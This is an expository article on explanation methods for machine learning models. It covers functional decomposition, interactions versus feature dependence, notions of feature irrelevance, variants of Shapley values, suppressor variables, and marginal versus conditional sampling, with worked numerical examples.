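# What explanation methods for machine learning can reveal, and how to choose and test one

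## What explanation methods report, and the kinds of relationship in a model

Explainable machine learning is the study of methods that let people see how a trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Early programs hardly needed such methods. MYCIN, a system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A modern model is a function with thousands or billions of fitted numbers instead of hand-written rules. To help someone understand why a loan application got a low score, an explanation method computes a summary far smaller than that function.

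Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd) and returns a prediction f(x). Each of the d inputs is a feature, such as a person's age, one pixel of an image, or a word in a text. The target, Y, is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as the price of a house. Lowercase letters stand for particular values of the features, and capitals (X1, X2) stand for the features as they vary across the data.

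A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a model gave a house a certain price, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as how its predicted prices vary with floor area. The most common local explanation is the attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as a list with one number per feature that divides the credit for a single prediction. They distinguish attribution from the model's interpretability, which is how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. For global explanations, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish how much a feature moves the predictions from how much it reduces their error. If the model has learned something false, a feature can move the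 predictions without reducing their error.

### Single-feature effects, interactions and feature dependence

A single-feature effect is a part of the prediction that depends on only one feature. It can have any shape. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) builds test functions from several such effects: a straight line (1.2x), a wave (0.9·sin(1.5x)), a U (0.8(x² − 1)), and an S that flattens at both ends (tanh(2x)). A function that is a sum of single-feature effects is additive, even if the effects are curved.

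An interaction is a part of the prediction that depends on two or more features jointly and cannot be split into single-feature effects. In an additive model, moving one feature from 1 to 2 changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the values of the other features, whereas with an interaction the change depends on those values. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) give the example of house prices, where longitude and latitude are each of little use alone but together identify the location.

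Feature dependence is a statistical relation among the features in the data, and it exists with or without a model. In the same housing data, a house's distance from the ocean is a useful predictor on its own, but it adds little once longitude and latitude are known, because the coordinates largely determine it.

People confuse interaction with dependence because both can make what two features explain together differ from the sum of what each explains alone. König and colleagues separate them with a made-up exam. Half the students do their homework, half study for at least ten hours, and three quarters do both or neither. Suppose each habit earns 4 points, so that there is no interaction. Homework alone then explains 9 units of the variance in points, and so does study alone, but the two together explain 12 rather than 18 because each habit partly predicts the other. If the scoring changes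 so that either habit earns 8 points and the second adds nothing, each feature alone still explains 9 units, but the pair explains 15, with the extra 3 coming from the interaction.

The effects of interaction and dependence on these scores can also cancel exactly. If X1 and X2 are independent standard normal features and Y = X1 + X2, each feature alone explains half the variance of Y and the pair explains all of it. If the features instead have a correlation of 0.5 and Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2, the shares are the same. Someone who had only these scores could not tell the first case, which has neither interaction nor dependence, from the second, which has both.

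### The four-feature example

A small model with known answers makes it possible to check what a method recovers. Let X1, X2 and X3 be independent standard normal features (mean 0, variance 1). Let X4 = 0.9·X1 + 0.436·Z, where Z is another independent standard normal variable, so that X4 also has variance 1 and correlates 0.9 with X1. The model is

f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3

and the target is Y = f(X) plus noise of variance 1. The model thus has one straight-line effect and one interaction, and it makes no use of x4. The data have one dependence, between X1 and X4.

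The term 2X1 has variance 2² × 1 = 4. The product X2·X3 has mean 0, so its variance is the average of X2² times the average of X3², which is 1. X1 is independent of X2 and X3, so the two terms do not covary, and the variance of the predictions is Var f = 4 + 1 = 5. The noise brings the variance of Y to 6.

Simple correlations with the target, Y, are a poor guide here to which variables the model contains. X4 is not in the model but has a correlation of 0.73 with Y, while X2 and X3 are in the model but have no correlation with Y.

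### Splitting a function into parts

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 how to sort a function's behaviour into single-feature effects and interactions. His functional decomposition, which statisticians also call the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), goes as follows when the features are independent:

1. Average the prediction over all the data. The result is a constant.
2. For each feature, hold it at a value, average over all the others, and subtract the constant. Repeating this for every value gives one function per feature.
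3. For each pair, hold both features fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two single-feature functions. What remains is the pair's interaction.
4. Do the same for triples and so on, up to the set of all features. Added together, the parts give back f exactly.

If we ignore X4 for now, the steps give a constant of 0 for the example. Holding x1 fixed gives 2x1, since X2·X3 averages to zero. Holding x2 fixed gives x2 times the average of X3, which is zero for every x2, and holding x3 fixed also gives zero. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, in general, a product of two independent features with mean zero contributes nothing to any single-feature function. The function for the pair (x2, x3) is then x2·x3, and every other part is zero.

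Real models are rarely this simple. A model with ten features splits into 1,024 parts: a constant, 10 single-feature functions, 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* notes that each additional feature doubles the count, and that parts with more than two features are hard to draw or interpret.

Requiring the parts to add up to f does not determine what each part is. The chapter gives an absurd example in which the first feature's function includes the number of shoes the reader owns, and the largest interaction corrects the resulting error. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives a more realistic example, writing one function of two yes/no features in four ways that seem to contradict one another. For instance, "x1 AND x2", which equals 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, always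 gives the same output as x1 + x2 − (x1 OR x2). Yet the first formula seems to have a positive joint effect and no single-feature effects, while the second seems to have two single-feature effects and a negative joint effect.

Hoeffding's steps remove this freedom because each part they produce averages to zero over any one of its features with the others held fixed. An interaction therefore contains nothing that a part with fewer features could hold. If the two yes/no features are independent fair coin flips, AND becomes 0.25 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5), plus an interaction of +0.25 when the features agree and −0.25 when they differ. OR has the same single-feature functions and the same interaction with its sign reversed. The three varying parts have equal variance, so the two single-feature parts account for two-thirds of the variance of each function.

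When the features are independent, the parts are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Selbæk and Hammer use this to define the additive share as the fraction of the predictions' variance that the constant and the single-feature functions reproduce. They prove that under independence no other additive function comes closer to the model in mean squared error. In the four-feature example the additive share is 4/5 = 0.80, and no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce the remaining 0.20.

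The split depends on the data as well as the formula. Suppose X2 and X3 had mean 2 instead of 0. Then x2·x3 = 4 + 2(x2 − 2) + 2(x3 − 2) + (x2 − 2)(x3 − 2), and the varying parts have variances 4, 4 and 1. The interaction now accounts for a ninth of the product's variance instead of all of it, although the model hasn't changed. This is reasonable because when x3 is nearly always positive, raising x2 nearly always raises the prediction.

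### What changes when features depend on one another

Bring X4 back, and "average over the others" becomes ambiguous. Fumagalli and colleagues compare three readings. The baseline version does not average at all: it sets the other features to fixed reference values. The marginal version draws the other features from the data without regard to the feature held fixed. The conditional version draws them from cases where that feature has the value in question. The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent. In the four-feature example they do not:

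| Part | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 2x1 | 2x1 |
| x4 alone | 0 | 1.8·x4 |
| x1 and x4 jointly | 0 | −1.8·x4 |
| x2 and x3 jointly | x2·x3 | x2·x3 |

Both columns add up to f. The conditional version gives x4 an effect because knowing X4 helps to predict X1, and it must then include an "interaction" to cancel that effect. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same pattern for linear functions of two correlated features, which have no interactions. The marginal column reflects the formula more closely, but it relies on the model's output at combinations such as x1 = 2 with x4 = −2, which almost never occur in the data and where a trained model may behave erratically.

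In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed the generalized functional ANOVA, which drops the requirement that all parts be uncorrelated. It requires only that each part be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) work out the parts explicitly for continuous features on a bounded range whose joint density stays above zero, and under this rule there is exactly one decomposition. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) reaches a similar result under two mild conditions, one of which rules out perfect functional dependence among the features. If X4 were an exact copy of X1, then 2x1, 2x4 and x1 + x4 would be equal on every row of data, and there would be no way to choose between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule still works and gives 2x1 and x2·x3, with nothing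 for x4.

So when features are dependent, the decomposition is unique only because of an added rule, and a different sensible rule gives a different answer. Even Hooker's rule can give unintuitive results. If X2 and X3 had a correlation of 0.5, the formulas of König and colleagues would split the product x2·x3 into two U-shaped single-feature effects, 0.4·x2² and 0.4·x3², plus a constant and a smaller interaction. Together, the two U-shaped effects would account for 64% of the product's variance.

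The additive share can also be misjudged when features are dependent. Selbæk and Hammer computed it on 13 real datasets by adding up partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. In 48% of the comparisons, predictors built from other explanation methods exceeded this supposed ceiling, because it is proven to be a ceiling only for independent features. The figure of 0.80 for the four-feature example still holds, because x2·x3 is uncorrelated with any function of a single feature, including X4.

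### Fixed forms

A function can contain any of these structures, but an explanation method returns its result in a fixed form, such as a number per feature, a curve per feature or a heatmap over an image. The hypothesis to test is that when a relationship doesn't fit that form, the method omits it, averages it out or attributes it to something else.

Simple examples produce each of these. For a standard normal feature, the best-fitting line to the U-shaped function x² is flat, so its slope doesn't show the effect. In the four-feature example, a curve for x2 that averages over x3 is also flat, although x2 matters for nearly every prediction. For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 2, x3 = −1, the prediction is 2 − 2 = 0. The −2 comes from x2 and x3 together, but a list with one number per feature has no entry for pairs, so some rule must assign it to x2, to x3 or to both. Shapley values, a rule from game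 theory, split it equally. The lecture notes *Lecture 10* give an example with two features correlated at 0.3, in which a feature with its own effect of +1 gets a score of exactly 0 because its share of the interaction and a correction for the correlation cancel that effect.

The limit also applies to models that are interpretable by design. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) argues that these "glass-box" models rely on additive decompositions, just as explanations produced after training do. Sarpong and Commey argue more broadly that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

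How much a fixed form loses depends on the model, but for tabular data the loss is often modest, at least if the form allows pairs of features. Ferrere and colleagues decomposed neural networks and XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) trained on six standard datasets, keeping only functions of single features and, for most models, of pairs. These functions reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance in the predictions. But variance is an average over the data, so a form that captures most of it can still miss a large effect in the single case that a local explanation covers. In the four-feature example, single-feature effects account for 80% of the variance, yet the interaction x2·x3 is larger in size than 2x1 for more than one input in five.

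## Deciding whether the explanation is about the model, the data or a cause

Someone explaining a model has to decide which relationship they want to know about before asking whether a method can represent it. "Does income matter?" can be a question about the model's formula, the people in the data, or what would happen if somebody's income rose. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) advise data scientists to write down what the recipient needs to learn before they pick a method. They found little published guidance on matching methods to those needs.

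Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the question precise by defining five ways a feature can be irrelevant.

| Kind of irrelevance | The feature does not matter if | A question of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output stays the same whatever value the feature takes, with the other inputs fixed | Lender: if I edited only the age field, could the score change? |
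| Marginal | the target is independent of the feature | Doctor: do people with this gene variant get the disease as often as people without it? |
| Conditional | the target is independent of the feature once all the other features are known | Doctor: does this blood test add anything to the results I already have? |
| Risk-based | the best achievable prediction error is the same without the feature | Lender: could we stop asking for job history and predict default equally well? |
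| Causal | setting the feature by intervention leaves the distribution of the target unchanged | Doctor: would lowering this patient's blood pressure change the risk of a stroke? |

Functional irrelevance is a property of the trained model alone. It can hold everywhere or only near one input. For example, if a credit model stops counting income above some cap, income is irrelevant for an applicant who earns well above the cap but still relevant for one who earns less than it. Marginal, conditional and risk-based irrelevance are properties of the data, although the risk-based kind also depends on which models the analyst is willing to fit. Causal irrelevance is a property of the process that produced the data.

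In the four-feature example, X4 is functionally irrelevant because f ignores it, but marginally relevant because it correlates with Y. It is irrelevant in the conditional and risk-based senses because X1 already contains all the information X4 has about Y. Whether X4 is causally relevant depends on whether X1 influences X4 or X4 influences X1, and the data fit both possibilities equally well.

Fairness rules involve the same choice. Raskutti and colleagues point out that common definitions of a fair model differ in how they require a protected attribute, such as sex, to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires a lender's predictions to be independent of sex. Equalized odds requires this only among applicants with the same true outcome, and counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on sex leave the predictions unchanged. A lender who deletes the sex column makes sex functionally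 irrelevant to the model, but the predictions may still violate demographic parity if occupation and spending habits reveal much the same information.

### How the answers come apart

Let two features be independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Y is 1 half the time whatever either flip shows, so each flip is marginally irrelevant. But if you know the second flip, the first determines Y. A geneticist who screened genes one at a time would discard both genes in a pair that was related to a trait in this way.

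When features are duplicated, a model can also depend on a feature that adds no information to the others. Suppose a lender's table holds the same income figure in two columns, X1 and X2, and the model computes ½x1 + ½x2. Each column is conditionally irrelevant because the other contains the same number, so the lender could drop either one without losing information. Yet changing either input alone changes the model's output. For example, f(0, 0) = 0 while f(2, 0) = 1. The columns are also not irrelevant as a pair, because dropping both would remove the income information.

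In a causal chain X → M → Y, the feature X affects the target Y only through M. Suppose a drug (X) lowers blood pressure (M), and the risk of a stroke (Y) depends only on blood pressure. Once a doctor knows the patient's blood pressure, knowing whether the patient takes the drug doesn't improve the prediction, so the drug is conditionally irrelevant. It is still causally relevant, and a doctor who took conditional irrelevance to mean the drug has no effect would withhold a drug that works. A common cause can lead to the opposite error, where a feature that only predicts the target is mistaken for a cause. Carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer because smoking leads to both, but taking lighters away would not prevent cancer.

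The risk-based answer can also differ from the conditional one. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and X2 and Y both equal X1². Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about Y. But if the analyst fits only linear models, dropping X2 raises the error from zero to the full variance of Y, because the best straight-line fit using X1 alone is flat.

### When one answer can stand in for another

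Each of these gaps closes under some condition, and Raskutti and colleagues derive several sufficient conditions. If a feature is independent of all the others and conditionally irrelevant, it is also marginally irrelevant. The converse does not hold, and XOR is a counterexample.

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the models considered include the true conditional distribution of Y and the error measure is lowest on average only when a model predicts that whole distribution correctly. Squared error is lowest on average when a model predicts the correct mean, so it misses a feature that changes how much outcomes vary without changing their mean.

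Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if Y equals f(X) exactly, f is sufficiently smooth, and the feature can still vary when the others are fixed. Real targets are noisy, and a trained model only approximates the process behind them, so it may not use an informative feature or may depend on a useless one. If we take the model's own output as the target, Y equals f(X) by definition, and redundant features are the main remaining concern.

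A causal reading requires randomisation. If a trial assigns doses at random, patients on the high dose do not differ systematically from the others in anything else, so marginal dependence between dose and outcome reflects an effect of the dose. The proof also requires that the recorded outcome be the one the assigned dose produced, and that the trial actually used the doses in question. Randomisation justifies a causal reading of the marginal comparison only. If the analyst adds blood pressure measured after treatment as another feature, the drug can become conditionally irrelevant again, as in the chain.

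### What a score of zero establishes

An explanation method is usually meant to detect one of these kinds of irrelevance, but a score of zero may not establish it. Correlation is meant to detect marginal irrelevance. It is zero whenever two variables are independent, but it can also be zero when they are dependent. In the four-feature example, X2 is uncorrelated with Y, but the two are dependent because the variance of Y is 5 when X2 = 0 and 9 when X2 = 2. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is zero only if the two are independent.

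A feature's Shapley value measures how much the model's expected prediction changes when that feature is revealed. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and averages the change due to that feature over all possible orders. A feature that never changes the expected prediction, whichever features were revealed before it, scores zero. But a feature can also score zero because its positive and negative changes cancel, so a zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant.

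Some versions use predictive accuracy instead of the expected prediction and can err in the other direction. In the chain X → M → Y, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y once M is known. But X improves accuracy in the orders where it comes before M, so its average contribution is above zero. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that such scores do not test whether a feature is dispensable, and their simulations of ten data-generating mechanisms support this.

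### Suppressor variables

The choice between these notions has led to a dispute over features that help a prediction but are unrelated to its target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. The target is a signal s, and the two features are x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where d is a disturbance. The best model, x1 − x2, recovers s exactly. It gives x2 a weight of the same magnitude as x1's, although x2 is independent of the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

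Let s and d be independent standard normal variables. Then x2 is marginally irrelevant. It is also causally irrelevant, because changing the disturbance d does not change the signal s. But x2 is functionally relevant, and it is conditionally relevant because x1 and x2 together determine s. Without x2, the best guess is x1/2, and the error rises from zero to half the variance of the target.

Suppose s = 1 and d = 2, so that x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the prediction is 1. Like the functional decomposition, Shapley values have a marginal and a conditional version, which differ in how they draw the unrevealed features. Marginal sampling gives 3 for x1 and −2 for x2. Conditional sampling gives 1.25 and −0.25, which shrinks the credit for the suppressor, x2, but does not remove it.

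Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version in which a doctor tests for diabetes with a blood glucose reading taken after the patient has eaten breakfast. In their made-up data, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they eat. A reading of 145 then means a 99% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate but only 15% after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading. Shapley values therefore count a heavy breakfast as evidence against diabetes. The inference is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against the disease.

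Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that crediting suppressors makes attributions unfit for most of their intended uses. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which allows a method to give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. This follows the definition of importance in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a benchmark on which many popular methods did poorly. Methods that break the requirement include LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and both kinds of Shapley value, as well as reading the weights of a plain linear model.

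Their case rests on what people do with the scores:

- **Validating a model.** Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution highlights it. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may then reject a sound model.
- **Discovery.** A researcher who looks for new disease genes among the highlighted features may pursue one with no association with the disease at all.
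- **Choosing interventions.** Changing a suppressor cannot change the target, even where it changes the prediction.

Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the example above, the model outputs s, which is independent of the disturbance d. If d changed in the real world, x1 and x2 would change together and the prediction would stay the same. By the same reasoning, a hiring model with a large weight on sex may be removing a sex-related distortion from another feature.

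The reply is that x2 gets credit because the model does respond to it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach this position by distinguishing observation from intervention. To explain the algorithm, one intervenes on its inputs, and one can change the number entered as x2 without changing x1. The output then changes by the same amount. If the instrument that supplies x2 broke and sent only zeros, the full error in x2 would pass into the predictions, and an engineer whose explanation had scored x2 at zero would have had no warning.

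Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the ranking from marginal sampling than with the one from conditional sampling. For a linear model, this result nearly follows from the definitions, because marginal sampling measures the effect of such changes to single inputs. The result also concerns only predicted default, and an applicant who made these changes might be no more likely to repay.

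For their second test, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional sampling now recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal sampling, because it also assigns importance to correlated genes that the lasso left out. Fitting a model that spreads weight over correlated genes and then using marginal sampling worked about as well, and took seconds instead of six hours. The experiment supports using conditional sampling to find correlated stand-ins, but it does not address the objection that conditional sampling also assigns importance to suppressors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of sampling as controversial.

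Both sides can accept every number in the example. Haufe and colleagues themselves write that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that a suppressor does depend on the target once the other feature is known. So the reply works for a lender who asks what changes the score. It does not justify concluding that age has something to do with the disease because the model responds to age, and doctors and scientists often want to draw that conclusion.

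In the XOR example, any method that meets the proposed requirement must score both flips at zero because neither alone is associated with Y, even though together they determine Y. It is safer to keep the attribution and separately check whether each highlighted feature is associated with the target. A feature that isn't may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and in either case its score doesn't show an effect of that feature alone.

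### When a causal reading is justified

Causal claims about a model's output are easy to test, because anyone who can run the model can change its inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that an ordinary partial dependence plot shows a natural direct effect on the output, which is the effect of changing one feature while the others keep the values they had.

To support a claim that a feature affects the outcome without randomisation, analysts commonly use the back-door criterion. It requires a set of observed variables that accounts for every common cause of the feature and the outcome and contains no consequence of the feature. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) stresses that observational data alone can neither confirm nor refute that a set meets this criterion. The analyst therefore has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence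 which.

Causal Shapley values are an attempt to use such a graph. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues keep the averaging over orders but treat each revealed feature as set by intervention, so its effects on other features count. In their example, season influences temperature, and a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. An autumn day and a winter day are both 13 °C, and marginal sampling explains the two predictions identically. The causal version credits season with the temperature expected at that time of year, so it can show that 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

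Causal Shapley values depend on the causal graph, even when the model and data stay the same. In the four-feature example with x1 = x4 = 1, the term 2x1 contributes 2 to the prediction. If X1 influences X4, or a hidden cause influences both, the causal Shapley values are 2 for x1 and 0 for x4. If X4 influences X1, they are 1.1 and 0.9, because setting X4 to 1 raises the expected value of X1 to 0.9. Under all three graphs, marginal sampling gives 2 and 0, and conditional sampling gives 1.1 and 0.9.

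Even with the right graph, these values describe effects on the prediction, and the target can behave differently. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still count a heavy breakfast against diabetes. They compared them with do-Shapley values, which measure the effects of interventions on the target itself, and with their own cc-Shapley values, which observe the feature in question but set the other features by intervention. For the suppressor with s = 1 and d = 2, the formulas give:

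| Score | x1 | x2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, marginal sampling | 3 | −2 | effect on the prediction of changing one model input by itself |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | 1.25 | −0.25 | change in the expected prediction on learning the feature |
| Causal Shapley | 2 | −1 | effect on the prediction of changing the feature in the world |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | effect on the target of changing the feature in the world |
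| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 | information about the target, with the other feature set by intervention |

The causal Shapley value of −1 for x2 may look odd, since changing the disturbance alone never changes the prediction. The value comes from the order in which x1 is set first. Setting x2 then lowers the prediction by 2, because x1 can no longer move with the disturbance. A feature's causal Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only if intervening on the feature makes no difference to the prediction, whichever other features, if any, are already set.

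The do-Shapley values are zero for both features because neither causes the signal. That is correct for choosing a treatment but doesn't help with diagnosis, where the useful features are often symptoms, which are effects of the disease. The cc-Shapley values keep the credit for x1 and remove it from x2. They also credit both XOR features, because the graph shows that each influences Y even though neither is associated with Y on its own. However, the cc-Shapley values need not add up to the prediction, and here they total 1.25 instead of 1.

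All scores that rely on interventions in the world require a causal graph. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding a valid one is difficult in general and often takes expert knowledge. They also note that a graph assumes each variable means the same thing throughout the data. This holds for "age" in a table of patients, but not for a pixel at a fixed position in a set of photographs.

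## Checking whether the features depend on one another

Marginal and conditional sampling give the same results when the features are independent, so it is worth checking how strongly the features depend on one another before running any explanation method. This check needs only the table of features, not the model or the target.

It starts with the correlation between every pair of features, which can miss curved relationships and those that involve three or more features. To catch these, the analyst trains a flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict each feature from all the others. The share of variance that this model predicts on held-out rows shows how far the other features determine that one. The two measures can differ widely:

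| Features | Largest correlation between any two | Share of variance the others can predict |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x4 in the four-feature example | 0.9 | 0.81 for each |
| A standard normal feature and its square | 0 | 1 for the square, 0 for the feature |
| Two independent coin flips, and a third feature that is 1 if they differ | 0 | 1 for each |
| Ten independent debts of equal variance, and their total | 0.32 | 1 for each |

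A linear regression would detect the link between the debts and their total but miss the links in the square and coin-flip examples. The second row shows why the analyst has to repeat the step for every feature. A number determines its square, but the best prediction of the number from its square is always zero, because the square doesn't determine the sign.

The last step is to cluster the features. Hierarchical clustering starts with each feature on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, with closeness measured by absolute correlation or by how well features predict each other. In the four-feature example, it merges x1 with x4 and leaves x2 and x3 unmerged. The analyst has to decide when to stop merging. Two features in the same group can be almost uncorrelated, even if each has a correlation of 0.7 with a third feature in the group.

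Features can have low pairwise correlations and still be completely redundant. Suppose each of 50 features is a random mixture of the same 12 hidden factors. The median absolute correlation is only about 0.2, but any one of the features can be computed exactly from the other 49.

### Two ways of removing a feature

Many explanation methods measure what a feature contributes by removing it, but a trained model requires a value for every input, so the removed value must be replaced. Marginal sampling takes the replacement from a randomly chosen row of data, while conditional sampling uses a value that is plausible given the remaining features.

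Marginal sampling creates inputs that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the four-feature example, x4 is within 1.31 of 0.9·x1 in 99.7% of rows, but shuffling x4 puts a third of the rows outside that range.

The shuffle does no harm in the example because the formula ignores x4, but a trained model has to extrapolate, which means predicting far from any data it learned from. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 rows in which the target depended only on x1, while x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Where there were data, the predictions varied with x1 alone. Where one feature was high and the other low, there were no data, and the predictions varied with x2 as well. A tree has no nearby rows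 to average in those regions, so it returns the average from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. Shuffling x2 moves rows into those regions and changes their predictions, which makes x2 seem important although it is irrelevant. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) considers this a flaw in any importance measure that shuffles without restriction, and proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

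Conditional sampling avoids impossible inputs but assigns importance to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal sampling gave BMI a score of zero. Conditional sampling gave it some importance because BMI is correlated with the inputs, and the scores of the other features fell. The explanation of a fixed model can therefore change when the analyst adds a column the model does not use. Chen and colleagues say this can help detect whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can do the same.

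They call marginal sampling "true to the model" and conditional sampling "true to the data". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Marginal sampling can show an engineer whether a model uses BMI or weight, which helps with debugging, while conditional sampling spreads credit over both and can reveal hidden dependencies. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) rejects the conditional approach because it "assumes causation based on correlation". This objection is a good reason not to use conditional sampling to find out what the model does with an input, but it matters less if the reader only wants to know how informative a feature's value is about the prediction.

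The choice between marginal and conditional sampling may make little difference in some applications. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025), in *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector*, applied two versions of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, to a real credit-risk database. One version used marginal sampling, and the other followed the paths through the model's decision trees, which roughly approximates conditional sampling. The results were very similar even with correlated features, although this doesn't show that either version was correct.

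### What conditional sampling costs

Marginal sampling needs no preparation because the replacement values are already in the table. Conditional sampling requires an estimate of the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, and an exact Shapley calculation needs one for every subset of features. Seven features have 128 subsets, and fourteen have 16,384 (Olsen and Christensen, 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*).

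One solution is to train a separate model for each subset of features to predict the original model's output from those features alone. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) says this should give the best approximation but can't scale to data with many features. For the fourteen-feature dataset, Olsen and Christensen report a runtime of three days, compared with 35 days for an earlier method. They used TabPFN, a neural network that was pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables and can make predictions from a new table without further training. On a dataset of eight measurements of abalone, TabPFN cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes and had a slightly lower error, although part of the speed-up came from different hardware. On a wine dataset, where the model to be explained was a random forest, TabPFN's error was about twice that of the best tree-based method.

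Accounting for dependence helps most when the dependence is strong. In a seven-feature version of the abalone data, the average absolute correlation is 0.89. Treating those features as independent gave an error of 8.7 in estimating the model's output from partial information, compared with 1.1 for the best method. In a diabetes dataset with an average correlation of 0.35, the errors were 0.20 and 0.13.

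### The Bank of England experiment

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much dependence between features matters in practice. They used two synthetic tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one table and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few pairs were much more strongly correlated. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

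They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model (a series of trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and a neural network. They explained each model with four methods: SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction; partial dependence plots; and permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true weights, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

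The rank correlation was close to 1 when the features were independent, but its median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and it was negative in some runs. In a list of ten features, a rank correlation of 0.8 means features are typically about 1.8 places from their true rank, and 0.3 means about 3.4 places, compared with 4.1 for a random order. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

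Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods become unreliable under realistic correlations. But they compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, and a model may have learned a different relationship. If a random forest relies on a feature that is only correlated with the one that drives the outcome, a perfect explanation of that forest will still disagree with those weights.

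Linear regression helps separate the two sources of error. Hooker and Mentch prove that if a least-squares model gives a feature the weight b, the feature's expected permutation importance is 2b² times the sum of its squared deviations from its mean. Correlations with other features don't appear in the formula. The feature's partial dependence plot is a line with slope b, and Chen and colleagues give its marginal Shapley value as b times its difference from its mean. So for features on the same scale, all three methods rank them by their fitted weights, however strong the correlations.

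With 50,000 rows, the fitted weights should also be close to the true ones, unless the features are almost completely redundant. Even if the other features predict 90% of a standardised feature's variance, the standard error of its weight is only 1.4% of the standard deviation of the noise. But if the 50 features were mixtures of twelve factors, the data could not determine the weights, and no explanation could recover them. This could happen even with a median correlation of 0.20, so an experiment of this kind should also report how well each feature can be predicted from the rest.

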